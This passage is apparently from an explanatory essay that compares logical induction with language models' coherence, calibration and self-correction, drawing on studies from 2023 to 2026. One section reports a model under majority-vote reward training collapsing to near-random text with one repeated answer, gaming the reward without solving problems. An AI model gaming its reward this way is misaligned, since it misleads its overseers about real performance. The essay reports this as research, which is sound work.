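Oesterheld and colleagues leave the reward for an untaken option undefined, and one of their examples shows why. An agent can take a sure 0.5 or a second option, which is worth 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Taking the second option therefore always yields 0, even though it is worth 1 whenever the agent declines it. A hypothesis that recommends the second option and predicts a reward of 1 loses a point every time it is tested. The agent learns to take the sure 0.5 almost every time, without having to decide what the second option would have yielded.

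Oesterheld and colleagues' theory repairs the mistake about taking 10, but only for hypotheses the agent is willing to consider. They compare these hypotheses to the possibilities that a Bayesian prior does not exclude.

The theory also covers only agents that learn to maximise the reward of the present decision and ignore its effect on later ones. Such an agent would take an option that gives a reward of 1 today and ruins every later decision. The model has no option that ends the sequence of decisions, so the agent can always learn from a bad test and carry on. Bostrom worried about errors that could not be corrected later, such as an AI rewriting itself to run permanently on a flawed decision theory while it was still looking for the right one. He suggested, as a possible safeguard, a deliberately simple interim decision theory that the AI would later replace.

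Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when several of these agents play against each other, they can converge to any combination of strategies, including coordinated ones, that gives each agent at least what it could secure by itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, two such agents might settle on mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Bostrom compares a good enough start to landing in the right "attractor basin", a region from which a process always reaches the same end. In these games, different starts can lead to different ends even though every agent meets the standard of rationality.

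### The rule that does the correcting

Logical induction supports a narrower version of Bostrom's claim about priors. A reasoner can start with nearly any probabilities and still reach good beliefs if its axioms are true, its rule for revising beliefs is sound, and proofs or observations eventually bear on the question. The theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation this takes, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out. A logical inductor does not represent goals, so the theorems about it cannot show whether a machine would correct a bad one.

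Bostrom limits the hope of self-repair to a superintelligence "whose fundamentals are sound". For a logical inductor, the fundamentals include the program that sets the prices, and the theorems assume that this program is correct. Christiano's confidence in a human-level reasoner depends on a similar assumption. Such a reasoner might well examine and improve its own methods, but the self-trust theorem does not show this, because it applies to a reasoner whose method already works.

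LIA cannot repair a programming mistake in its own market maker. Suppose the market maker can never set a price above 90 cents. Every theorem then stays at 90 cents or less, and a trader that buys theorems and waits for the proofs gains at least 10 cents a share for as long as the program runs. The trading firm's profits grow without limit, which cannot happen in the correct program, but no part of LIA checks the profits for signs of a fault or rewrites the market maker. Even if the faulty program proved the theorem "this market maker never sets a price above 90 cents", it would still price that theorem at 90 cents or less.

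## Coherence, calibration and predictable revision in language models

The theorems about logical inductors do not apply to language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model learns from a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. It meets none of the theorems' main assumptions.

| What the theorems assume | What a trained language model has |
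|---|---|
| A stream of verified theorems that never stops growing | Text of mixed accuracy, which ends when training ends |
| Unlimited running time | A limited amount of computation for each answer |
| Every polynomial-time trader competing for influence | One network, with no separate predictors that gain or lose money |
| An explicit price for every sentence | Probabilities for the next token, and whatever confidence it states when someone asks |

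The biggest difference is that a language model usually stops learning. Its *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, are set in training and normally stay fixed once people start using it. It answers its millionth question with the same weights as its first, so convergence "in the limit" does not describe it. A logical inductor's prices on day 1,000, by contrast, take account of the previous 999 days. A language model can still change its answer within a conversation by writing out more reasoning or reading something new, but this does not update its weights.

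A fixed model would fail the logical induction criterion if it always gave even one theorem a probability of 0.9, so measuring the size of a model's current errors is more useful. Researchers have tested whether models' probabilities are consistent with one another, whether revisions to those probabilities are predictable, and whether models' confidence matches how often they are right.

### Betting against a model's forecasts

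*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) treats a model's forecasts as prices and calculates how much profit an arbitrageur could guarantee by trading on inconsistencies between them. The test doesn't require knowing how the events turn out, so it works even for questions about 2028.

The bets go through an automated market in which the price moves as the arbitrageur trades. Moving the price of a claim from p to p′ earns ln(p′/p) dollars if the claim is true and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) dollars if it is false. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to "A" and 0.6 to "not A". The arbitrageur moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55, which add up to 1, and gains about 1 cent whether or not A is true. In general, if the model gives p to A and q to "not A", the guaranteed profit is

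−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

This measure penalises the same gap more heavily when a probability is near 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to 0.1 less than 1, but they give the arbitrageur almost 6 cents.

The test uses ten such rules. For each, Paleka and colleagues had a model write sets of logically related questions, based on questions from prediction platforms and news articles. They put each question to the forecaster separately and counted a set as a failure if the guaranteed profit was at least 1 cent. o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, failed often.

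| Rule | Failures, platform questions | Failures, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| A and "not A" add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Two wordings of A get the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| If A implies B, then B is at least as likely | 27% | 18% |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 57% |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |
| P(A) equals the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by P(B) and P(not B) | 47% | 45% |

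The last rule resembles the principle that a reasoner should not expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction.

Models with more coherent forecasts tended to be more accurate, though the relationship varied by rule and question set. On the platform questions, the correlation between violations and forecasting error was 0.92 for the rule about P(B given A) and 0.60 for the rule about "not A". On the news questions, the correlation for the "not A" rule was −0.36. The sample of models was small, and Paleka and colleagues note that part of the relationship may reflect better models doing better at both.

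They also tried to improve forecasts by making them coherent. Their program asked GPT-4o mini several related questions, found the consistent prices that the arbitrageur would move to, and used those as the new forecasts. This reduced violations of the rule it was correcting, but it did not reliably improve accuracy or reduce violations of other rules. A forecaster that knows nothing can pass the tests for "not A", for rewording and for the weighted average by giving every question a probability of 0.5.

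### Scores of newer models

By 2025, some models scored almost perfectly on simpler tests. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares the probabilities that a model gives to the possible outcomes of the same event. It has one measure for outcomes that exclude each other and another for chains in which one outcome implies the next, and a perfect score on either is 1. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 0.995 on the first measure and 0.999 on the second. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.995 and 0.987, and the older GPT-4o scored 0.994 and 0.930.

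Models do much worse when they answer the related questions separately. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster that searched the news before answering. Its probabilities for a claim and its negation should have summed to 1, but the total was typically off by about 0.22 (an average squared error of 0.047). For sets of three or more outcomes, exactly one of which had to happen, the total was typically off by about 0.47.

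Some of this inconsistency is random variation. Averaging ten runs of the forecaster on each question cut the violations by about half, which suggests that the same question often gets different answers on different runs.

A more demanding test checks all the bets that an arbitrageur could combine, instead of one rule at a time. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock. They divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges and asked for the probability that the return would fall in each combination of ranges, except none and all four. This made 14 questions, each asked in a separate session. They repeated the test for 100 pairs of stock and date.

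For each set of answers, they calculated the largest profit that an arbitrageur could guarantee per dollar staked. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the next, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The last probability should be the sum of the first two, 0.7833. An arbitrageur who buys a third of a share in each narrow range and sells a third of a share in the combined range gains 1.1 cents whatever the stock does.

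*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) points out that without the limit on stakes, an arbitrageur could make any Dutch book as profitable as desired by multiplying all the stakes, so the test could show only whether a set of probabilities is coherent, not how far it is from coherence. With the limit, the profit equals the smallest margin within which every probability can be adjusted to make the whole set coherent. If the guaranteed profit is 20 cents, at least one probability has to change by 0.2 or more, as when a model gives 0.7 to both "A" and "not A".

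The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Even the best model left a profit of at least 0.1 cents in 48 of the 100 cases. Rounding could account for at most 0.005 cents.

Accuracy varied much less. Brier scores (the average squared error) ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, although the more coherent models were generally more accurate. Coherence also depended on the prompt. Telling GPT-OSS-120B how often past returns had fallen in each range made its forecasts more coherent, but adding a relevant news headline made them less coherent. Irrelevant details could increase the guaranteed profit tenfold.

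This sensitivity makes it harder to say what a model believes. A logical inductor assigns one probability to a sentence on a given day, but a language model may give different probabilities for the same claim depending on the rest of the prompt. Andrews and Sarkar therefore describe coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may not correspond to any underlying belief.

A guaranteed profit proves that the tested answers are exploitable. If a model keeps making such errors on new questions, a trader that can find them could profit without limit. But no single test can settle whether the model meets the logical induction criterion, because any finite list of prices can be the beginning of a logical inductor or of a market that traders will exploit without limit. A model may also pass because the tester left out the questions that would reveal an error. In Andrews and Sarkar's test,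 adding questions can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it.

### Coherent forecasts that are wrong

Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster can be perfectly coherent while being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent. The experiment with GPT-5.1 shows that this is a practical problem when repairing incoherent forecasts.

Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of repairing the same forecasts, using 1,587 questions that each came with a set of related questions written by another model.

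| Method | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Change in violations of implication |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a language model to reconcile the forecasts, without training it for this | +4.0% | −100% |
| Replace the forecasts with the nearest consistent ones | −2.8% | −100% |
| Average ten runs of the forecaster | −6.6% | −53% |
| Train a model to reconcile the forecasts using the forecaster's reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |

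The untrained model removed every measured violation but made the forecasts less accurate. The trained model left some violations but improved accuracy the most. Much of its advantage came from reading the reasons behind each forecast, without which the improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3 to 2.7 percent. If a model gives 0.7 to both "A" and "not A", logic requires at least one number to change but does not determine which. The evidence behind the two forecasts may show that one rests on a mistake.

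Developers can also penalize inconsistency during training. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) describes a model that loses points when an arbitrageur could profit from its answers. This is closer to logical induction than repairing finished forecasts is, because the arbitrageur's bets change the model that produces the probabilities. The median error on negated claims was 0.282 with ordinary training, 0.118 after adding a reward for accurate probabilities, and 0.0015 after adding the arbitrageur as well.

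The arbitrageur bets only on the kinds of inconsistency that the developers give it, whereas LIA eventually includes every efficient trader. The paper also warns that larger models may seem more coherent partly because they have become "more confidently degenerate". The measure of guaranteed profit cannot distinguish this from a real improvement.

Training for accuracy can also improve coherence unevenly. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied the 2024 checks to Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, before and after training it to forecast. The arbitrageur's profits fell by 15 percent overall and by 67 percent for pairs in which one claim implies the other, but rose by 46 percent for negated claims. The training did not reward the model for giving A and "not A" probabilities that add up to 1.

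### Changes of mind that are predictable

The probability a logical inductor assigns to a sentence today is close to the probability it expects to assign later. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests a related property in language models. A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected later value equals its present value. If a model's beliefs behave this way, nobody can use its initial belief to predict which way further reasoning will move that belief on average.

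The test has four steps.

1. A model reasons about a question, such as whether an event will happen.
2. A second model, GPT-4o, reads the reasoning and rates the belief expressed at different points on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. For each pair of ratings, the researchers subtract the earlier belief from the later one to get the update.
4. Across many questions, they fit the line

update = M × earlier belief + constant.

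The slope M is the Martingale Score. If it is positive, high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which the researchers call *belief entrenchment*. For example, if M is 0.1 and a model starts with a belief of 0.8 on one question and 0.3 on another, the gap of 0.5 grows by 0.05 on average. A negative score means that high beliefs tend to fall relative to low ones.

The Martingale Score measures how a model's beliefs change across a group of questions, without asking the model how it expects them to change. The theorem about logical inductors concerns the reasoner's own expectations. Still, a logical inductor's high prices could not keep rising by a predictable amount indefinitely, because a trader could profit by buying at the earlier price and selling at the later one.

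Logical induction is also a better standard than ordinary probability theory for this experiment, which mostly tests what a model does with information it already has. A logically omniscient reasoner would never revise its probabilities without new information, but a logical inductor may.

In their study, He and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The questions came from forecasting platforms, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views, and reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Each model received either no special instruction, an instruction to think critically, or an instruction to favour its initial view.

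When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instruction and subject. The average was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for the Reddit debates. These scores apply to a single step of reasoning, so the effect can build up. If the score stays at 0.1 for five steps, the average gap between high and low beliefs grows by about 61 percent.

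Asking the models to think critically made little difference. The average score over all the experiments was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instruction. Forecasts from a debate between two copies of a model showed no clear entrenchment. Of their 18 scores, 12 were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

On the forecasting questions, scores further from zero were associated with less accurate forecasts. The researchers did not establish this for the paper reviews, possibly because acceptance is an unreliable measure of a paper's quality.

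A model can score zero even if its changes of mind are predictable. If every belief rose by 0.1, the change would be predictable, but the slope would be zero because high and low beliefs moved by the same amount. The constant in the equation would reveal this error, but the score doesn't include it. The line can also miss a pattern, such as beliefs near 0 and 1 rising while those near 0.5 fall.

The ratings are another source of error. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the score to AI agents choosing experiments, notes that noisy estimates of belief bias it. Suppose a model's beliefs are a perfect martingale with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the judge adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. When the judge rates an earlier belief too high, the next update looks too low. The expected score is then

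−0.05² / (0.2² + 0.05²) ≈ −0.06.

Independent errors of this kind cannot explain the positive scores and may have hidden some entrenchment, but errors that persist from one rating to the next could have a different effect. GPT-4o's ratings correlated well with those of two human judges (0.88 and 0.72), but each judge rated only about 20 problems.

Researchers can measure a model's probabilities for its next output directly instead of using a judge. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) takes this approach and cites a 2024 result by Falck and colleagues, who found that language models violated the martingale property in artificial tasks with known correct probabilities. The evidence for predictable revision therefore does not depend entirely on GPT-4o's judgments of arguments. But He and colleagues did not systematically study models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, so their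 scores may not describe newer reasoning models.

### Why training can reward false confidence

Pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, tends to produce good calibration. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI found that the pretrained model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers closely matched how often those answers were right. The match was much worse after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce outputs that earn higher rewards.

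*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why language models are well calibrated after pretraining. Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to the text it is learning from. If the model gives too much probability to a group of texts, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the penalty. Training therefore tends to remove this kind of average error if the model can make that adjustment. A trader puts similar pressure on a logical inductor by selling a group of overpriced sentences.

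A well-calibrated model can still make false statements. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated model should produce false birthdays at least about 20 percent of the time. A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but pretraining does not teach it to do this whenever it lacks the information.

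Later training could teach the model to admit uncertainty, but most tests discourage it. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, makes the same argument.

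They propose to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's probability of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 80 percent sure would expect to lose a point by answering, so it should abstain.

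This would remove the reward for guessing, but it would not make a model's confidence accurate. A model that overestimates its chance of being right would still answer when it should abstain.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured calibration before and after reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. They trained it on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have to be unsure. One version received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Another also had to state its confidence q and received

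- 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer
- −q² for a wrong answer.

A model whose answer has a probability p of being correct gets the highest expected reward by stating a confidence of q = p. The expected reward is then p², so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be correct. If that answer has a 60 percent chance of being correct, the expected reward is 0.36 when the model states 60 percent and 0.20 when it claims to be certain.

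With a logarithmic penalty instead, a model could sometimes do better by answering wrongly on purpose. This penalty grows without limit as the model's confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100 percent. A model with a 60 percent chance of being right would expect a reward of about −0.07 if it stated its confidence honestly. If it gave an answer it knew to be false and stated a confidence of 0, it would earn exactly 0.

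The researchers measured *expected calibration error*. They sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence, then averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighting each band by its number of answers. A model whose stated confidence is always 90 percent but whose answers are right 60 percent of the time has an error of 0.30.

| Version of the model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
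|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Also rewarded for honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning seems to have improved calibration on HotpotQA only because the model gave more correct answers. A model that always stated 100 percent confidence and was right 63 percent of the time would have a calibration error of 0.37, which is the figure in the table. The model's confidence was also no better than chance at separating its correct answers from its wrong ones. On the other tests, where accuracy hardly changed, its calibration got worse.

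The reward for honest confidence nearly removed the error on HotpotQA and reduced it on the other tests, with little or no loss of accuracy. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence helped much less, lowering the error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34.

The remaining error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions matters because a model that is calibrated on one group of questions may be miscalibrated on another. The theorems about logical inductors cover every group that an efficient rule can pick out, though some guarantee only that the error keeps returning to zero. A language model's developers can check only the groups they think to test, and the model's weights do not adjust when users later ask other kinds of questions.

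Researchers disagree about how well one reward can improve both accuracy and calibration. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, also find that rewarding only correct answers leaves models too confident when they are wrong. But they argue that the adjustments that increase accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration, and they train the two separately. On mathematics and programming questions, their method matched the accuracy of ordinary training and had the best calibration of the methods they compared.

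This is consistent with the proof that honest confidence and the best available answer earn the highest reward. That behaviour may still be hard to reach through training, because each step changes weights that affect both the answers and the stated confidence.

The confidence levels a model tends to report at the start can also make calibration harder to train. If it almost always reports 95 percent, training has little chance to reward a lower number such as 40 percent. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies this problem and first trains models to use a wider range of confidence levels, with targets based on the results of their own repeated attempts. This improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

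Even a model trained to report calibrated confidence can give inconsistent confidence levels. Damani and colleagues had their model answer the same question several times, averaged its confidence in each different answer, and added up the averages. Since only one answer could be correct, the total should not exceed 1. The totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar questions. When the total is above 1, an arbitrageur could profit by betting against all the answers at the odds implied by the model's confidence.

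## Self-correction in language models with and without outside feedback

A logical inductor corrects its prices because the deductive process keeps settling bets, regardless of those prices. Language models often have no such source of answers, and researchers have tested what happens when a model has to check its own answers instead.

A model can correct its mistakes in three settings. It can revise while it writes a single answer, with its weights fixed. Developers can change its weights during training, based on how good its answers are. They can also train a new model on an earlier model's output.

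### Asking a model to check its own work

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and then answer again, for up to two rounds of review. In one version, the researchers stopped as soon as the answer was correct, while in the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

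They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems in arithmetic, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Model and test | First answer | After review, stopping at a correct answer | After two reviews with no outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
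| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |

Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction, but they had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. Accuracy cannot fall under this procedure, because the model never revises a correct answer. Even random guessing would help. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so replacing GPT-3.5's wrong answers with random picks from the other four would fix half of them in two tries and raise its score from 75.8 to 87.9 percent, nearly as high as the score in the table.

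Without outside feedback, a review has to be very reliable to help a model that is already accurate. GPT-4 initially answered 191 of 200 GSM8K problems correctly. Even if it had fixed all 9 mistakes, spoiling 10 of its correct answers, or about 5 percent of them, would have lowered its score. When GPT-3.5 changed its answer to a GSM8K problem, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

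On GSM8K, letting three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another was less accurate than taking the most common of nine independent answers. The copies debated for two rounds, using nine responses per problem, and got 83.0 percent of the problems right, compared with 88.2 percent for the most common answer.

### The same mistake from someone else

A model may leave a mistake uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. To separate these explanations, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, which the model then continued. In the simplest example, the question was 1 + 1 and the mistake was the answer 3. The model corrected the 3 when it was in the user's message but not when it was in its own answer.

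Tsui defines the *blind spot* as

1 − (accuracy after its own mistake) / (accuracy after the user's mistake).

If a model reaches the right answer 80 percent of the time after a user's mistake but only 28 percent of the time after its own, its blind spot is 65 percent, the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models that had no special training in reasoning.

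Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average, so these models often had the necessary knowledge. Tsui traces the problem to their training examples. In most of the sets of ordinary example conversations Tsui examined, the typical response contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two large sets of responses written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the median numbers of such words per response were 30 and 170. Training one small model on 5,306 of these responses cut its blind spot by 76 percent, even though almost none of them were about mathematics and most of the tests were.

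Reasoning models had almost no blind spot. For each pair below, the figures are accuracy after a mistake in the model's own answer.

| Ordinary model | As it is | With "Wait" added | Reasoning counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, without extended reasoning | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

The title of the 2023 paper is therefore out of date for reasoning models, which regularly recover from mistakes without outside help. But the two experiments measure different things. Every problem in Tsui's test starts with a mistake, so a model would score higher if it always objected. In the 2023 experiment, always objecting would have led it to change correct answers to wrong ones.

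Models could also often recognise the mistakes that Tsui inserted. When Tsui instead presented mistakes that models had made on their own as a user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the rest, in which case rereading would not help.

Reasoning models do not need the correct answer while they write, but their developers usually used correct answers to train them. Reinforcement learning of this kind rewards the final answer, so a response that goes wrong and recovers gets the same reward as one that never went wrong. The outside feedback comes during training, and the model keeps a habit of checking afterward. The theorems about logical inductors do not cover this kind of revision. A single answer is more like one day's pricing than a sequence of days, because no independent result arrives while the model writes, unless it can run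 a program or consult a proof checker.

### Training on the majority answer

If the most common of several answers is usually better than a single answer, developers could train a model on its own majority votes. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model. The model answered each problem 32 times. Every response that gave the most common answer received a reward of 1, and the others received 0. If 18 responses gave the answer 12 and the other 14 gave 15, the model was rewarded for answering 12, even if the right answer was 15.

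This worked well at first. The model's accuracy roughly doubled on competition problems it had not trained on. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as a model trained on the correct answers. With the third and hardest set, DAPO, it kept pace until about step 400 to 600 and then got much worse, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving gradually. Accuracy also collapsed on an easier set when training went through the problems more than twice.

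After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Its reward had jumped at the same time, because identical answers always agree. Shafayat and colleagues explain that the reward encourages consistency whether or not the answers are correct, so a model can earn the highest possible reward by ignoring the question.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on a single problem, rewarding a model's most likely answer drives the probability of that answer to 1 as training continues. If a model initially gives a wrong answer a probability of 40 percent and the right one 35 percent, it ends up certain of the wrong one.

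A logical inductor would fail in the same way if its bets paid out according to its own prices. The earlier market had a 90-cent trader and a 20-cent trader, and it opened at 55 cents. If a share paid a dollar whenever its price was above 50 cents, the 90-cent trader would win every round and soon set the price alone. The price would then rise to about 90 cents even if every sentence in the series were false.

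Other researchers saw similar collapses. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model that worked through a problem correctly and then gave "0" as its final answer, because "0" had become the consensus. Its responses also became shorter, while a model trained on correct answers wrote longer ones. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested rewards based on majority votes and on the model's own confidence. Under prolonged training, only a model specialised in mathematics stayed stable with majority votes, and it collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was its confidence.

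Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to prevent or delay the collapse. Training only on the easiest third of the DAPO problems delayed it, and agreement among the model's own answers was enough to identify those problems. Another method was to stop training when accuracy peaked, which they determined using 1 percent of the problems, held back with their correct answers. This requires very little outside information, but the model's own reward could not have replaced it, because the reward was still rising when accuracy fell.

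### Why wrong votes can still teach

The early gains need an explanation too, since a majority vote on one problem adds no information about the right answer to that problem. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes them to the effect that problems have on one another during training. Each problem in a training step contributes a small change to the model's weights, and the program applies the sum. Because all the problems share the same weights, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the other problems largely determined whether its answer improved.

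Wrong votes therefore do little damage unless the errors on different problems push the weights in the same direction. Suppose someone flips each reward at random with probability 0.3. A correct response then gets an average reward of 0.7, and a wrong one gets 0.3. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.4, so the average change in the weights is smaller but still in the right direction. For a flip rate of ε, the gap is 1 − 2ε, which is positive when ε is below one half.

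In the experiments, randomly flipping up to 30 percent of the rewards preserved the direction of the change. Flipping the same share by a common rule did not preserve it. That rule penalised the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest wrong ones. Errors in majority votes behaved like the random flips. On 76 problems where the majority was wrong, the combined change still made the right answer more likely in 82 percent of cases.

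This result holds for the individual training steps that Wilson and colleagues examined, and the model trained on correct answers still performed better in the end. They expect majority votes to fail when a model makes the same error on many problems, as with a common misconception, or when it revisits the same problems until its errors build up. A consensus on "0" is an extreme case of a shared error because it pushes the weights in the same direction on every problem.

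Shared errors are also the ones a logical inductor is best at removing. If many prices are wrong for the same reason, a trader can use one simple rule to bet against all of them and profit when proofs settle the bets. A model trained on its own votes has neither a trader to exploit its shared errors nor proofs to settle the bets.

### Proof checkers as a source of answers

Training on correct answers normally requires problems that somebody has already solved. A proof checker removes this limit for mathematics. In Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics, a computer checks every step of a proof. Developers can reward a model for any proof that Lean accepts, including proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before. PulseAugur's *OpenAI's neural prover masters olympiad math problems with iterative learning* summarises an early example, in which a language model searched for Lean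 proofs of school olympiad problems and then trained on the new proofs it found.

Of the three settings, training against answers or proofs that the model cannot influence is the most like logical induction. In both, results come from an independent source, and whatever produced wrong answers loses influence. But logical induction's guarantees don't apply to this training, because the training ends.

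Like a deductive process, Lean accepts only what follows from the axioms, but it only checks proofs that people or programs submit. A complete deductive process finds the proofs itself, so it eventually produces every theorem, including those the reasoner considered very unlikely. With Lean, a model that wrongly dismisses a conjecture and never tries to prove it gets no correction, much like an agent that never tries an action it undervalues. A failed proof doesn't refute the conjecture either, because another proof may work. A program could act as a deductive process by listing all possible Lean proofs in order of length, but it would take far too long to reach most interesting theorems.

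### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the results were at different stages of verification and that some without a Lean version could contain errors. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version.

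In February 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review. In August it released ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Each came with a formal proof that a machine could recheck, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

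The manuscripts are evidence of how much a model can now do within one answer. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result used as much computation as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing *Scientific American*, reports that nearly all the results came from one AI agent responding to one prompt. A model could hardly complete a long proof this way without catching some of its own mistakes.

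The model did not catch all of its own errors. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, says experts found them. On either account, a later check found the error after the model had presented the proof as finished.

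Human checking is slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He told *New Scientist* that seven seemed relevant to him and only one had been formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs without a Lean version.

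Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI released only the results it considered significant enough to publish. Outsiders would also need to see the failed attempts to estimate how often the model is right when it presents a proof as complete.

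### What a Lean proof leaves open

Even a result with a Lean proof can come with a faulty paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a simple example. They wanted to prove that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

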